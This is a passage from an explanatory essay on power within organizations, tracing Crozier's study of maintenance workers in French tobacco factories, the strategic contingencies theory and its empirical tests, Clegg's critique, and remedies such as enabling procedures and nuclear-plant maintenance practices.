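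The example does not prove a "direct ratio" between advantage and rarity either. If advantage rose in proportion to rarity, halving the number of open matters would double it. In the example, going from four open matters to two triples the total advantage, while going from two to one raises it by only a third. Crozier probably did not mean the phrase mathematically, and his evidence would not support that reading. His two main cases were both tightly regulated French organizations, and he acknowledged that the French data limited his model. Testing the claim would require comparing similar groups under stricter and looser rules.

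The power gained from controlling a rare uncertainty also depends on what alternatives the other groups have. Suppose the fifth group is a machine repair crew, and the others find an outside repairer who can keep the loss down to 1 hour. The crew's advantage over each of them falls from 4 hours to 1, even though there is still only one open matter and the crew is as skilled as before. Emerson also counted the cost of an alternative. If the outsider's fee were worth 2 hours of output, a group that fell out with the crew would lose 3 hours in all, so the crew's advantage would be 3 hours.

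The example assumes that new rules leave the harm from a matter they don't settle unchanged, but in practice they may increase it. A long stoppage would have been an inconvenience anywhere, but under the tobacco factories' rules on output and seniority, production workers could also lose pay or their usual machine. Under such conditions, a strict organization can increase a repairer's actual power, not just his advantage. This seems a better argument for Crozier's first claim than the small number of uncertainties.

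Crozier described another case, this time at the top of a hierarchy, in which discretion seems to matter more because it is scarce. The prefect, whom the French state appointed to run an area's administration, could make exceptions and adjustments that nobody under him could. Crozier thought that being the only person in the system with discretionary power added to the prefect's prestige. The middle-ranking officials around him were cautious and submissive, and claimed to have no responsibility for decisions. The prefect's high rank would have impressed them anyway, so one can't tell how much of their deference came from the rarity of his discretion.

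An expert's independence does not by itself give her power over others. An archivist may arrange her day as she pleases because nobody else understands the filing system, but if nobody needs the files, she has no power over anyone. Crozier's maintenance workers had both independence and power, which made it easy for him to move from one to the other in his argument. Strict rules can't make people depend on the archivist, though they can protect her from interference.

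Crozier also thought the process could reinforce itself. Other employees resent the groups that draw power from the remaining uncertainties, and they demand more impersonal rules and more centralized decisions to end these privileges. If the new rules don't specify how the privileged group does its own work, they may only weaken the people around it. The group's advantage then grows, and the resentment continues. This plausibly explains how an organization could end up with many rules and a few very strong groups, although it depends on the privileged group escaping each new round of rules.

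### Rules as a source of uncertainty

In this account, uncertainty is mainly what rules fail to remove. Crozier and Friedberg also described "artificial" uncertainties, which come from the organization's own arrangements, including its rules, and can counterbalance the "objective" ones. Suppose a manager cannot judge whether a repair is necessary but decides who attends a training course that every repairer wants. The repairers then have a reason to tell her honestly whether the repair is needed.

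Crozier and Friedberg thought that an organization had to create some artificial uncertainties of this kind before its members could bargain at all. They warned that if the organization tries too hard to suppress the power that grows out of the work itself, the power of official positions may become unbearable, and that if it does not try hard enough, privileges multiply. They did not say how to find the right point between the two. Their general answer, quoted by Kuty, was to let more people into the bargaining with more freedom and choice, since only power can fight power. In the invented factory, this would mean giving the four regulated groups back some discretion that the repair crew cared about.

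According to Crozier and Friedberg, every formal rule can create artificial uncertainty. This fits Gouldner's observation that people bargain over whether to enforce a rule. Crozier noticed the same thing among the petty officials under a French prefect. They complained about having to apply every regulation without any leeway, but they used the little power these formalities gave them as fully as they could.

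Maintenance workers in the tobacco factories Crozier studied had the exclusive right to do repairs because of a rule, though no rule could set how long a repair should take. Crozier's statement that their privileges came from the impossibility of introducing a rule, and not from the rules themselves, is therefore too simple.

The work-to-rule strike is a clear case of employees using rules to bargain. Suppose a postal depot's regulations require a 20-minute check of each van before it leaves. The drivers normally spend 5 minutes checking only what tends to go wrong, and everyone accepts this. If they all do the full check one morning, a depot with 30 vans loses 30 × 15 minutes, or seven and a half hours, of driving time. Management can hardly punish the drivers for following its own regulations.

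The drivers' usual shortcut was a favour, though people may not have seen it as one until the drivers withdrew it. Strict rules require only formal compliance, so management has to ask for anything more. Crozier thought this put the organization in a weak bargaining position, always having to beg for support.

If Crozier and Friedberg are right that rules create new uncertainties, the claim about rarity has a problem. The rule about vans settles what a driver must check, but he can still choose whether to apply it sensibly or literally. People in an organization with many rules may therefore have many things to bargain over. In the invented factory, suppose each of the four regulated groups could make the repair crew lose 1 hour a week by working to rule. The crew's advantage over each group would fall from 4 hours to 3. We therefore cannot tell how rare power is in an organization just by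 counting the matters that its rules do not mention.

Working to rule is a clumsier tactic than slow repair, however. One driver who checks his van with unusual care delays only his own round, so the drivers have to act together. Their action hurts customers and colleagues as well as the manager they are trying to influence. A maintenance worker could act alone and delay a single machine. He could also deny that he was delaying it, which a group of strikers who want concessions cannot do for long. This may be why rules left production workers with some means of defence but did not make them as powerful as the maintenance workers.

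### What limits this power?

A group whose power comes from other people's dependence on it has to keep the organization running. Crozier and Friedberg describe an organization as a set of games in which each player pursues his own interests. A player who wants to keep playing and benefit from it must choose a strategy that also helps the game continue. The repair crew in the example can threaten each group with the loss of 4 hours. If it imposed that loss every week, the factory would lose 16 hours of output, and the crew's own jobs might eventually be at risk. The threat is therefore useful mainly while the crew does not have to carry it out. This limit was probably weaker in the tobacco monopoly than in a private firm, since a state monopoly had little reason to fear that competitors would put it out of business.

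Emerson thought that an unequal relationship was unstable because the stronger party would be tempted to exploit it, and he used his definition of dependence to derive four ways of restoring the balance. The weaker party can care less about what the stronger one provides, or find another source. It can join with others so that the stronger party has nobody else to turn to, which is roughly how union membership protected the production workers. It can also make the stronger party value the relationship more, usually by giving it status. Emerson noted that prestige is convenient for this because many recipients value it highly and the giver loses little by granting it.

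Emerson distinguished these responses from another, in which the weaker party changes her values so that giving way hurts less but the imbalance remains. A production worker who comes to believe that a good colleague always does favours for the repairman will feel more comfortable without gaining any power. An outsider who judged power by the amount of open resentment would miss the repairman's power here.

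Superiors have further means of retaliation. Pesqueux, in an essay that places Crozier among other theorists of power, describes the hierarchy's formal power as a check on the expert's power. A manager who doesn't understand a repair may still be able to transfer the repairer, refuse him leave or hire someone else. The check works only if she can withstand the consequences, and the director in Crozier's story thought he could not.

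The power also depends on other people not understanding the task too well, so publicity can threaten it. When Crozier's team presented its results to the Monopoly's workers, most of the maintenance workers denied or challenged whatever did not fit their domineering attitude towards production. The union officials among them instead tried to tone down the attack. Crozier and Friedberg concluded that these men needed the conflict to stay hidden, because too much attention would have threatened their position in both the union and the shop. The officials may also simply have been more tactful, since they had to face the production workers at the next union meeting.

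A group that keeps its methods secret has trouble showing that its work is difficult or that its members do it well. A repairer who wants higher pay has to convince management that his job takes skill, but if he explained that skill fully, management could use his explanation to start writing a repair manual.

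## Does the finding hold in other organizations?

In the tobacco factories, the men who repaired the machines also led the unions, so Crozier could not tell how much of their power came from the repairs alone. Comparing many departments in several organizations might separate such causes. A team at the University of Alberta in Canada, which the English organization researcher David Hickson joined in 1968, made an early attempt at this. In *Power and Uncertainty in Organizations*, Hickson recalled twenty years later that the team had chosen its topic because of a footnote in a 1962 textbook. According to the footnote, Crozier was about to publish a book suggesting that power goes to those who can control areas of uncertainty. Hickson proposed that the team develop and test this idea.

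### From repairmen to departments

In *A Strategic Contingencies' Theory of Intraorganizational Power*, Hickson, Hinings and colleagues (1971) asked why some departments have more say than others. Crozier had mostly studied people and small groups, and was surprised that some had power over their superiors. Hickson's team compared whole departments and looked for the source of their power in the division of labour. When an organization divides up its work, each department relies on others to deal with events it cannot handle itself. The team used the term "strategic contingency" for an uncertain event that other departments' work depends on, so that whoever handles it gains power.

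According to the theory, a department controls strategic contingencies through a combination of three conditions:

- It copes with uncertainty, which means that it deals with unpredictable events well enough for other departments to carry on as if they were predictable.
- It has low substitutability, so nobody else could easily do its work.
- It has high centrality. The theory divides this into pervasiveness, the number of other departments its work connects with, and immediacy, how quickly the organization's main work suffers if the department stops.

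In *Horizontal Power Differences*, a thesis on power between departments, O'Byrne (1996) explains that the theory includes three ways of coping with uncertainty. In a brewery, for example, the buyers might prevent uncertainty about the barley supply by signing a long contract. The sales department might warn of a poor summer early enough for other departments to plan for it. If a tank fails, the production department might absorb the shock by brewing a different beer that week.

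O'Byrne also shows why a department's pervasiveness and immediacy can differ. A finance department is linked to everyone through the budget, but the factory might keep running for some time if budgeting stopped. A purchasing office may deal with far fewer people, yet production could soon halt if the office stopped ordering materials.

The theory changes Crozier's idea because it holds that a department gains power by coping with uncertainty, not just by facing it. A sales department that never foresees a fall in demand in a very unstable market has a difficult job, but this gives it no power. It gains power if it can spare the other departments the consequences.

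The two theories can make opposite predictions. Suppose one repair crew always mends a machine within the hour, whoever asks, while another takes anywhere from one hour to six, depending partly on how people have treated the crew. The Alberta theory predicts that the first crew will have more power because it copes better. Crozier's reasoning implies that the second will, because its colleagues have a reason to keep it happy. The theories agree only if the reliable crew could choose to become unreliable. A test that measures how well departments cope, but not how much choice they have about it, therefore leaves out half of Crozier's explanation.

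The theory counts prevention as a way of coping with uncertainty and therefore as a source of power, but O'Byrne notes that preventive maintenance would have greatly reduced the tobacco workers' control. Prevention probably brings power only as long as others cannot copy the skill.

### Breweries and packaging factories

The Alberta team chose small breweries and then packaging factories for their test. Hickson explained that these were ideal because they all had the same easily understood departments. Hinings, Hickson and colleagues published the results in *Structural Conditions of Intraorganizational Power* (1974). Lucas reports in *Organizational Power and the Information Services Department* (1983) that the data covered 28 departments, four in each of seven manufacturing firms.

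Coping with uncertainty was most closely connected with power, followed by immediacy, low substitutability and then pervasiveness. But coping did not seem to be enough on its own. Lucas reports that powerful departments tended to have moderate or high scores on more than one condition, and that immediacy mattered most when the urgent work also reduced uncertainty for others.

Suppose a research department scores 9 out of 10 for coping but only 1 for immediacy, because nobody would miss it for a year, while a production planning department scores 5 for each. Adding the scores would make the two departments equally powerful, with 10 points each, but if each condition multiplied the effect of the other, planning would be well ahead, with 25 against 9. This formula is only an illustration, but the 1974 findings look more like multiplication. That makes sense, because even a brilliant solution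 to a problem gives little leverage over people who can wait a year for it.

Hickson thought the project produced clear results, but the general pattern deserves more trust than the ranking of conditions, because 28 departments allow only very rough estimates. If one condition had a correlation of 0.6 with power (where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one), the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.29 to 0.80. Two conditions would have to differ a lot before anyone could say which mattered more. The departments were also not really independent. If production was the strongest department in most of the firms, the data may largely reflect one fact about production.

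We can also learn little from the sample about Crozier's claim that strict rules increase whatever power remains, because the Alberta team chose the firms for being similar.

### A department that should have been powerful

Henry Lucas, a researcher at New York University, used the theory to predict, wrongly, that the information services department, which ran a firm's computers, would be among the most powerful. Once a budget office had put its work on the computer, its manager had to rely on the computer staff to get the figures out on time and could no longer hire temporary staff or arrange overtime instead. Lucas also thought the computer staff would be hard to replace, because they usually documented their systems poorly.

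He tested this in 40 plants belonging to three multinational manufacturers of containers, electronic equipment and chemicals. The 136 managers who took part rated five departments on scales from 1 to 7. The table gives some of the average ratings.

| Rating | Accounting | Engineering | Marketing | Production | Information services |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 3.86 | 5.10 | 4.71 | 5.70 | 3.43 |
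| Influence on decisions | 4.19 | 4.64 | 4.95 | 4.97 | 2.97 |
| Others depend on it | 5.43 | 4.49 | 3.95 | 5.64 | 4.72 |
| Difficult to replace | 4.17 | 5.25 | 4.55 | 4.96 | 4.35 |
| Severity of a disruption | 4.26 | 5.31 | 5.06 | 6.53 | 4.68 |
| Follows set procedures | 5.99 | 4.42 | 3.81 | 4.61 | 5.29 |

Information services came last for both power and influence, but the managers also rated it low on most of the conditions that should have produced power. They thought it helped them cope with uncertainty in general and that the firm would soon notice if it stopped, but they saw its work as fairly routine and considered it easier to replace than any department except accounting. Lucas had misjudged the department, so its low ranking does not show that the conditions do not matter. He concluded that his data generally supported the theory.

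His mistake still points to a practical weakness, because an observer who knew both the theory and the department could not tell in advance how much its colleagues would feel they needed it. This would probably not have surprised Crozier and Friedberg. They wrote that the importance of machine breakdowns was specific to the Monopoly and far from obvious beforehand, so an investigator had to discover it by studying the relations between the groups.

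The accounting figures may be more interesting than the ones Lucas set out to explain. The managers said they depended on accounting almost as much as on production, but gave it much less power. Accounting also followed set procedures more than any other department and was the easiest to replace. It resembles the pay clerk, who has nothing to bargain with because he must pay everyone on a fixed day. Five averages cannot prove that discretion explains the difference, but they suggest that dependence alone does not predict power well.

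### Clinics, universities and executives

Irit Cohen and Ran Lachman tested the theory outside manufacturing, in a study of 27 units in nine small health clinics in Israel, reported in 1988. Units had more power if they coped with uncertainty and if their work connected them with many others. When the researchers controlled for these two conditions, neither a unit's professional status nor how hard it was to replace made a significant difference.

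That seems odd, since one might expect doctors to owe much of their power to being irreplaceable by a receptionist. But the professional units may also have coped with the most uncertainty, and a sample of 27 would hardly be large enough to separate the effects. Cohen and Lachman suggested that how work flowed through a clinic might explain why some of their results differed from those in larger North American organizations. Pervasiveness had ranked last in the breweries and packaging factories, but in the clinics it was one of only two conditions that mattered. Coping with uncertainty mattered in both settings.

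Hambrick applied the theory to individual executives in *Environment, strategy, and power within top management teams* (1981). Executives had high power if they coped with the main demand of their industry's environment, either through the function they headed or through the way they gathered information. Power also depended on the firm's strategy, so different executives might be powerful in two firms in the same industry if, for instance, one firm competed on price and the other on new products.

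This result complicates the idea that uncertainty comes first and power follows. No single executive has much control over an industry's environment, but executives do choose a strategy. A head of research who persuades the board to compete on new products has helped create the contingency that makes her important.

Saunders (1990), in *The Strategic Contingencies Theory Of Power*, used questionnaires and interviews with 54 administrators at five universities to compare the original theory with a modified one. In the original, the three conditions together give a department control over contingencies, and this control gives it power. In the modified version, control is a separate factor that changes how strongly the conditions affect power. Suppose an admissions office predicts student numbers very well, but the university's president decides how many to admit. The office copes well but has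 little control, so under the modified theory its skill would bring it less power than if it made the decision itself. Saunders found partial support for the modified theory.

The modification brings the theory closer to Crozier's view that people need some freedom of action before others' dependence can give them power. But partial support from five universities is not strong evidence for the modification.

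Astley and Zajac (1990), in *Beyond Dyadic Exchange*, argued that a department's power comes from its place in the workflow of the whole organization, and their findings supported this. Emerson's equation encourages looking at departments one pair at a time, since it compares how much A needs B with how much B needs A. In a factory, for example, a testing laboratory and the production department may need each other equally. But if nothing can leave the factory without the laboratory's approval, shipping, sales and finance also have to wait for it, and they may side with the laboratory against production.

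Results also varied between settings. O'Byrne reports that a 1982 study by Saunders and Scamell found stronger correlations in some industries than in others, and that two studies of university departments reached somewhat conflicting results. Some of this variation may come from changes in the theory. Medcof (1997), in *Strategic Contingencies and Power in Networks of Internationally Dispersed R&D Facilities*, notes that researchers disagree about how to define the conditions and how many there are. His own list leaves out coping with uncertainty and instead includes how critical a unit's work is to the firm's success. Payroll is critical in most firms but hardly uncertain, so a study that used his list could support the theory without providing any evidence about uncertainty.

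### What do managers report when they rate power?

Lucas asked managers how powerful they thought each department was. Such opinions are easy to collect, and colleagues often know things that an organization chart does not show. But a manager who admires the production department may rate it highly on everything, including power, coping and importance. The ratings would then correlate even if neither coping nor importance had caused the department's power.

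Some of the correlation in Lucas's study may come from the wording of his questionnaire. His power score averaged four questions about the power a department had from contributing to profits, preventing disruptions, holding a formal position and solving problems. Preventing disruptions and solving problems are, more or less by definition, ways of coping with uncertainty, so it is unsurprising that the power score correlated with the score for coping with uncertainty.

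His separate influence score avoids this problem because it measures how much say a department had in particular decisions, such as prices, new products, equipment and budgets. For each department, the correlation between influence and power was between 0.37 and 0.52, so the two scores measured related but not identical things. Marketing was clearly behind production in power but almost level with it in influence, so whether a department counts as powerful depends partly on which question the researcher asks.

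Louis Pondy, a critic whom O'Byrne discusses, thought researchers should take reputations seriously for another reason. People defer to those they believe, rightly or wrongly, to be powerful, so a reputation for power can bring real influence. This is a fair point, but it makes the ratings harder to use as a test of the theory. If a department has influence because everyone wrongly believes it is indispensable, its ability to cope with uncertainty explains very little of that influence.

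Some researchers have measured what departments do or receive as well as what people think of them. In a 2007 test, Niv Ahituv and Nava Carmi distinguished perceived power from participation power. They found that a unit's information affected its power both directly and through the type of unit it was. Studies of universities by Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik related departments' power to their control of resources such as grants, though these studies relied partly on reputations. Taking part in decisions and controlling money are better evidence of power than a colleague's opinion, but they don't directly measure power in Emerson's sense, which is the resistance that one party could overcome in another. To measure that, a researcher would need to record cases where two departments wanted different things and see which one gave way.

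Rating whole departments would also have missed much of what Crozier found. The production workers in the tobacco factories were careful not to offend the particular man who looked after their machine. If five department heads had rated maintenance as a whole, their answers might have shown that it was influential, but not that a low-ranking repairman was the real boss of the shop. The quantitative tests therefore address a related claim about departments more than Crozier's original observation about people of low rank.

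### Does control bring power, or does power bring control?

These difficulties would matter less if researchers could show that a department's power rises after it begins to cope with a new uncertainty and falls after it stops. Lucas acknowledged that he could not show this, because he collected all his data at one point in time. A correlation between coping and power could equally mean that power makes a department better at coping, since a powerful department can obtain more staff and better information. It can also protect its work from competitors. The maintenance workers did this when they removed the plans of the machines, so being hard to replace was partly a result of the power it was supposed to explain.

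Lachman, who had studied the Israeli clinics with Cohen, tried to settle the matter in 1989. According to O'Byrne, he used the Alberta team's method on health care units at two points over two years. Each time, he found the expected connection between power and the theory's conditions. But once he allowed for a unit's initial power, changes in the conditions did not correlate with its later power. The best predictor of a unit's power was the power it already had. Lachman suggested that coping, centrality and low substitutability might be signs of power rather than its source.

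This is the most damaging result for the theory, though it does not refute it. Two years may be too short. If people's opinions of a department take five years to catch up with its work, Lachman would have found no effect even if the theory was right. The conditions may also have changed too little during the study to affect anything.

Measurement error adds to the problem, because it does more harm to a measure of change than to a measure of a fixed level. If a questionnaire is equally accurate on both occasions and the scores are equally spread out, the reliability of the change between them is

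(r − s) / (1 − s)

where r is the reliability of each measurement and s is the correlation between the two sets of scores. Suppose the questionnaire has a respectable reliability of 0.8 and units keep roughly the same position, so that s is 0.7. The reliability of the change scores is then 0.1 / 0.3, or about 0.33. Two-thirds of the variation in the measured changes would be noise, and a real effect could easily disappear in it. These values are invented, but they show why it is much easier to find a correlation at one moment than to find its cause over time.

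Cathy Enz, another critic discussed by O'Byrne, proposed that departments gain power when they can define which problems are critical. No organization can attend to every uncertainty it faces, so its managers have to decide which ones matter. Enz found that departments had more power if their values resembled those of senior management. If a company's directors worry mainly about costs, for example, its finance department does not have to prove that costs are the problem. Enz tried to combine this explanation with the Alberta theory, which she still thought had some use.

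O'Byrne's own research gives this view some support. He studied three young companies and found that staff worked out which issues were critical from what their leaders did and talked about. This shared understanding made the power of certain departments seem legitimate. Power differences took a different form in each company, depending partly on how close the leaders were to the departments. Three cases are too few to show how common this process is, but questionnaires about coping would miss it.

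O'Byrne retells a more direct example, which Pondy reported from a university that Pfeffer and Salancik had studied. Budgets there depended on student numbers, which suited the powerful departments. When enrolments shifted dramatically towards the weaker departments, a directive ended the link between enrolments and budgets. Pondy took this as evidence that the powerful had changed the rules in their own favour. The university might also have wanted to protect all its departments from sudden swings, and the story has been relayed by several people. If Pondy was right, a researcher who arrived after the directive would have found that student numbers no longer brought power, and might have concluded that they had never been important.

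Researchers working in factories, clinics and universities have repeatedly found that units which cope with important uncertainties tend to have more power. They have not agreed on how the other conditions rank, and the evidence is mixed on whether changes in the conditions lead to changes in power. Lachman did not find that they do, but Gregory Crawford, in a 1997 study of libraries, found that the theory's conditions were related to changes in a library's power, which he measured partly by its share of the institution's budget. Most of these tests date from before 1991.

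The tobacco study has an advantage over the questionnaires because Crozier could describe how a particular woman lost her pay or her place when a repair took a long time, and why she therefore had to be careful with the man who did it. This mechanism makes it more plausible that control of repairs produced some of the maintenance workers' power. It does not show how much, or explain how they had obtained the exclusive right to repair machines.

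### Whose uncertainty counts?

The sociologist Stewart Clegg thought better measurements would not fix the theory's main fault. In *A sociological critique of an organizational theory of power*, he argued that Hickson and his colleagues had explained how managers influence one another but had taken for granted the wider context of power in which this happens. He rejected this kind of explanation for organizations altogether and made similar objections to other theories that treat power as an exchange between parties.

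A brewery shows what the objection might mean in practice. Under the Alberta theory, the production department would have more say than accounts because a halt in brewing quickly hurts everyone else. A worker who does not know whether he will have a job next month also faces serious uncertainty, but nobody on the board gains power by resolving it unless his union can make it the board's problem too. The theory does not explain why a halt in production counts as a crisis for the organization while the worker's insecurity counts as his own affair. To explain that, one would have to ask who owns the brewery, what the owners want from it, and what the law allows them to do.

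The same objection applies to the tobacco factories, where the maintenance men's power depended on an earlier decision about who should bear the consequences of a stoppage. A broken machine worried production workers because the rules made them make up the lost output or move elsewhere. If the Monopoly had guaranteed everyone's pay and position during a breakdown, the machines would have failed just as often, but the workers would have had much less reason to please the maintenance men.

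Crozier and Friedberg replied to this general line of criticism, citing an earlier book by Clegg in a note. They denied that power relations merely result from structures imposed from above or express "patterns of social domination". In their view, every social relation involves some bargaining over power, and treating it as a function of a larger system of domination would not remove it. They held that abolishing the existing hierarchies would not remove it either, because people who had to work together without bosses would still depend on one another unequally.

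This is convincing against anyone who thinks that power in the workplace would vanish if ownership or class relations changed. A cooperative whose members had equal votes would still need someone to repair its machines, and that person might still keep the others waiting. But Clegg's objection does not depend on that claim. He could accept that bargaining exists everywhere and still insist that a wider structure determines what people bargain over and what they lose if they fail. Crozier and Friedberg came close to conceding this in a note on their method, where they wrote that the games people play depend on whether cooperation is voluntary or forced, and on whether one set of actors dominates the others.

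Clegg's argument also has a gap, because a structure that affects everyone cannot by itself explain differences between the people in it. The foremen and the maintenance workers worked for the same state monopoly, under the same rules and in the same class society. The foremen ranked higher in the shop but still lost the power struggle. Explaining this requires the details Crozier collected about who could and could not repair a machine, and who suffered while it was broken.

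Crozier's account starts with most of the rules already in place. Yet he and Friedberg recognized that even technical constraints are made by people and can be changed in the long run. Their approach therefore leads to the question of how the Monopoly's rules came about and who had the power to shape them. Part of the answer, as Crozier knew, is that the unions themselves had fought for the seniority rules. Those rules later helped to make slow repairs so hard on the less senior women who ran the machines.

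## Can an organization take this power away?

Slow repairs hurt production workers in the tobacco factories partly because of the Monopoly's own rules, which it could have changed without altering the machines. It could also have trained more people to do repairs or kept spare machines. These remedies act on different conditions of power, so managers need to know why people depend on a group before choosing a remedy.

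### What each remedy changes

Suppose a machine operator loses €10 in pay for every hour her machine is out of order. A repair takes at least one hour, but the repairer can stretch it to five, and no one can prove he did. He can cost her up to 4 × €10 = €40 by being slow, which gives her a good reason to stay on friendly terms with him. The table shows how four remedies would change this amount if management tried each on its own.

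| Remedy | What it acts on | What he can still cost her by being slow |
|---|---|---|
| A display shows the fault and the normal repair time, so he can stretch the job to two hours at most | Uncertainty | €10 |
| An outside repairer can get the machine running within three hours of the breakdown | Substitutability | €20 |
| A spare machine is ready for her within half an hour | Centrality | €0 |
| A pay rule guarantees her 80% of her wage during a breakdown | Dependence | €8 |

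The figures are invented, and other figures would rank the remedies differently. All four remedies make her less dependent on the repairer, though the spare machine and the pay rule do so without changing the repair itself.

The spare machine looks best here because she loses the same €5 however slowly he works. But it helps only until it breaks down too. A stock of half-finished goods has the same weakness, since it can keep the next shop busy for a day but not for a month. Spares and stocks protect people from one slow repairer much better than from a strike by all the repairers. The director in Crozier's story feared a strike, so he would have needed people outside the maintenance service who could repair the machines.

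The pay rule moves part of the cost to the employer. If the repairer wastes four hours, the operator loses €8 and the factory pays her €32 for standing idle. Management then has more reason to keep the repairer happy, but this may still be an improvement, because managers usually have more ways to deal with a slow repairer than a junior operator does.

Sometimes the best substitute for a repairer is the machine's user. *Two Types of Bureaucracy* (Adler and Borys, 1996) describes how Xerox discovered this with its photocopiers. In the 1970s the copiers became so complicated that users often walked away from paper jams, which led to idle machines and expensive service calls. Xerox had long tried to make copiers that needed no intelligence from the user, and had shown a monkey operating one in a television commercial. It eventually redesigned them so that users could understand them. The parts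 a user could safely handle were colour-marked and at the front, and the technician's parts were further back.

Paper jams no longer required a technician, even if they happened just as often. The redesign made technicians easier to replace for small repairs, though not for large ones, without removing the uncertainty itself. Some machining shops did the opposite and locked the control panels to stop operators from meddling with the programs. Operators there had to call a technician when something went wrong, so the attempt to control them made them more dependent on technicians.

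### Why experts resist

To take this power away, somebody has to write down what each fault looks like and how long it takes to repair, and often only the repairer knows. His position is strong only as long as nobody can rationalize his task, so if he writes a good manual he gives away his advantage. This explains why the maintenance workers hid the plans of the machines. Crozier called their attitude "practical conservatism" because they were more practical than anyone else about the work but naturally opposed to anyone who wanted to reorganize it.

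Management could try to buy the knowledge. Crozier thought that people rarely agree to participate in an organization's decisions without a substantial reward, since participation exposes them to pressure from others involved. The cigar makers in Vanuxem's story accepted individual checks in return for a higher piece rate. A repairer would probably want more than that, because once others have read his manual, he has no means of resisting if management later cuts his pay or his job. He therefore needs a promise he can trust, such as secure employment, and managers who have long been at odds with their repairers may find it hard to make one.

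However, an expert who does not explain his work may be unable to, rather than unwilling. Colmellere (2015), in *Repair in Socio-technical Systems*, cites research showing that repair specialists cannot fully explain some of their own skills. A maintenance technician she interviewed at a pharmaceutical plant said that he judged the equipment by its noises, smells and heat. Even if he had willingly written a manual, he might have left out much of what a beginner needed.

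Managers can also help keep knowledge unwritten. *Organizing Maintenance Work At Two American Nuclear Power Plants* (Bourrier, 1996) describes a French nuclear plant where managers acknowledged workers' skills only tacitly, for example by leaving gaps in the procedures. Workers filled the gaps to show that they were competent and to keep some autonomy and power. If management had completed the procedures, it would have taken away the only recognition these workers received for their skill.

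### Why more rules can make the problem worse

An organization that cannot get the experts' cooperation may write more rules for everyone else. This can contribute to the vicious circle Crozier described, in which resentment of the experts' power leads to new rules. Because these rules don't affect the experts' own task, they increase the experts' advantage.

Suppose production workers complain that a repairer mends his friends' machines first. Head office responds by requiring him to take breakdowns in the order they occur and, to avoid disputes, forbids the foreman to change that order. The repairer can still favour his friends through how long he spends on each repair. The foreman can no longer send him to an urgent job or reward him for a quick one, so the workers have lost a possible ally.

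Crozier thought that an organization was a bureaucracy precisely because it could not learn from its mistakes and repeal bad rules. When a rule deals badly with a case, people demand a more complete and precise rule. The groups that suffer from the problem use it to strengthen their own position instead of asking for the freedom to solve it. The managers who decide are far from the shop floor and can do little except add rules and centralize.

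Change therefore tends to come late and all at once. Crozier described long periods of routine interrupted by short crises, when people at the top of the organization impose a reform everywhere, even in places that had no problem. Such a reform can remove local privileges, but it often centralizes decisions still further. During the crisis, people also have to depend on a few individuals with unusual freedom to act, which renews their fear of personal power and so their demand for impersonal rules.

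The older French ministries partly addressed this problem by relying on separate groups of senior civil servants, the *Grands Corps*, to carry out reforms. These officials had their own recruitment, training and careers, which protected them from pressure by the staff they were reforming. Such an outsider might have resisted the maintenance service better than the plant's director did, but he would still have needed somebody to tell him whether a machine was really broken.

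The vicious circle is plausible, but Crozier based it on two French organizations and thought that a French fear of face-to-face dependence helped to sustain it. The circle also does not apply to every new rule. The Monopoly strengthened its maintenance workers by banning anyone else from repairing the machines, but a rule requiring them to leave the plans beside each machine would have weakened them, at least if somebody could enforce it. The number of rules an organization has matters less than whom they restrict and what they let other people learn.

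### Rules that help and rules that only compel

Paul Adler and Bryan Borys, then at the University of Southern California, made a similar point about how employees feel about rules. They argued that researchers had paid too much attention to the number of written procedures and not enough to their type. "Coercive" procedures are meant to force effort and obedience from reluctant employees, while "enabling" ones are meant to help employees master their work. Adler and Borys identified four features that distinguish the two:

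- Repair: employees can deal with breakdowns and mistakes themselves.
- Internal transparency: employees can see how a process works and why its rules exist.
- Global transparency: employees know how their own task fits into the rest of the organization.
- Flexibility: employees can adapt a procedure to the case in front of them.

At one company, engineers wrote the quality procedures without giving reasons, and workers had to sign them like a contract. Workers secretly found ways around them. Another company discovered that its engineers were skipping steps in the procedure for changing a product design. A task force found that some steps were unnecessary in certain cases, so it wrote a new procedure with four routes and guidelines for choosing among them.

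NUMMI, a car factory in California that used Toyota's methods, had very detailed procedures, but workers and supervisors wrote them together. Workers timed their own tasks and proposed improvements. If someone departed from the procedure, either the worker needed more training or the procedure needed changing. The factory had eliminated its methods engineers, the specialists who traditionally decided how others should work. Detailed rules replaced these specialists because the people who had to follow the rules also understood them.

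For repairs, the distinction suggests that a good fault guide should show an operator what has gone wrong, why, and what she can safely do about it. A guide that only tells her to call maintenance and record the time might help management spot a slow repairer, but she would depend on him as much as before. A shop might need both kinds of guide, since some faults are too dangerous for operators to touch.

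The evidence for this approach is limited. Adler and Borys proposed a theory, and the studies they reviewed mostly measured satisfaction, stress and commitment. A worker can like a procedure without gaining any power from it. Adler and Borys also thought that enabling rules require employees and the organization to have similar goals. An expert whose influence depends on keeping his task obscure does not want it made clear, so the approach may be hardest to use where parallel power is strongest.

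Even a helpful procedure can become a means of control. One company introduced a system to make design changes easier to track, but under time pressure some managers used it to push their own engineers and to criticize rival departments. A senior manager had to insist that such procedures should be "used as tools, not weapons". Employees who have seen this happen will reasonably hesitate to put their knowledge into the next system.

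### Maintenance at two nuclear plants

Mathilde Bourrier, a French sociologist who used Crozier and Friedberg's method, studied maintenance at two American nuclear plants in 1992 and 1993. She focused on planned shutdowns, when crews refuel the reactor and carry out hundreds of repairs, tests and modifications on a tight schedule. Workers had to follow written procedures exactly, although no procedures could cover everything they might find. Bourrier found that workers at both plants were able to comply with the rules, even though the setting seemed ideal for parallel power.

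The two plants achieved this in very different ways. At the plant she called A1, only engineers based on the site could change a maintenance procedure. The plant had as many of these engineers as foremen, and during a shutdown they worked in the foremen's offices, so a crew could usually get a change quickly. Teams of 20 to 30 people spent up to eighteen months looking for anything that might disrupt the schedule. Management then froze the plan four months before the shutdown and discouraged even good ideas after that.

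At the other plant, A2, the foreman and his crew wrote the change themselves. For equipment important to safety, a committee of senior managers had to approve it first. The committee normally met every morning but could meet at any time. The managers paid less attention to the technical details than to how the crew had decided a change was needed. Quick approval also removed a reason to bypass the procedure. Workers at the French plant had done so when they expected delays.

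A1 mainly reduced uncertainty through preparation and made sure help was available for what remained. A2 let the people who faced the uncertainty make official decisions about it. A foreman at A2 had influence over an important matter, but he used it openly and had to justify it to his superiors. The hierarchy therefore included a kind of power that elsewhere might have developed outside it. Both solutions required a great deal of attention from skilled people, which a cigarette factory might not have thought worth paying for.

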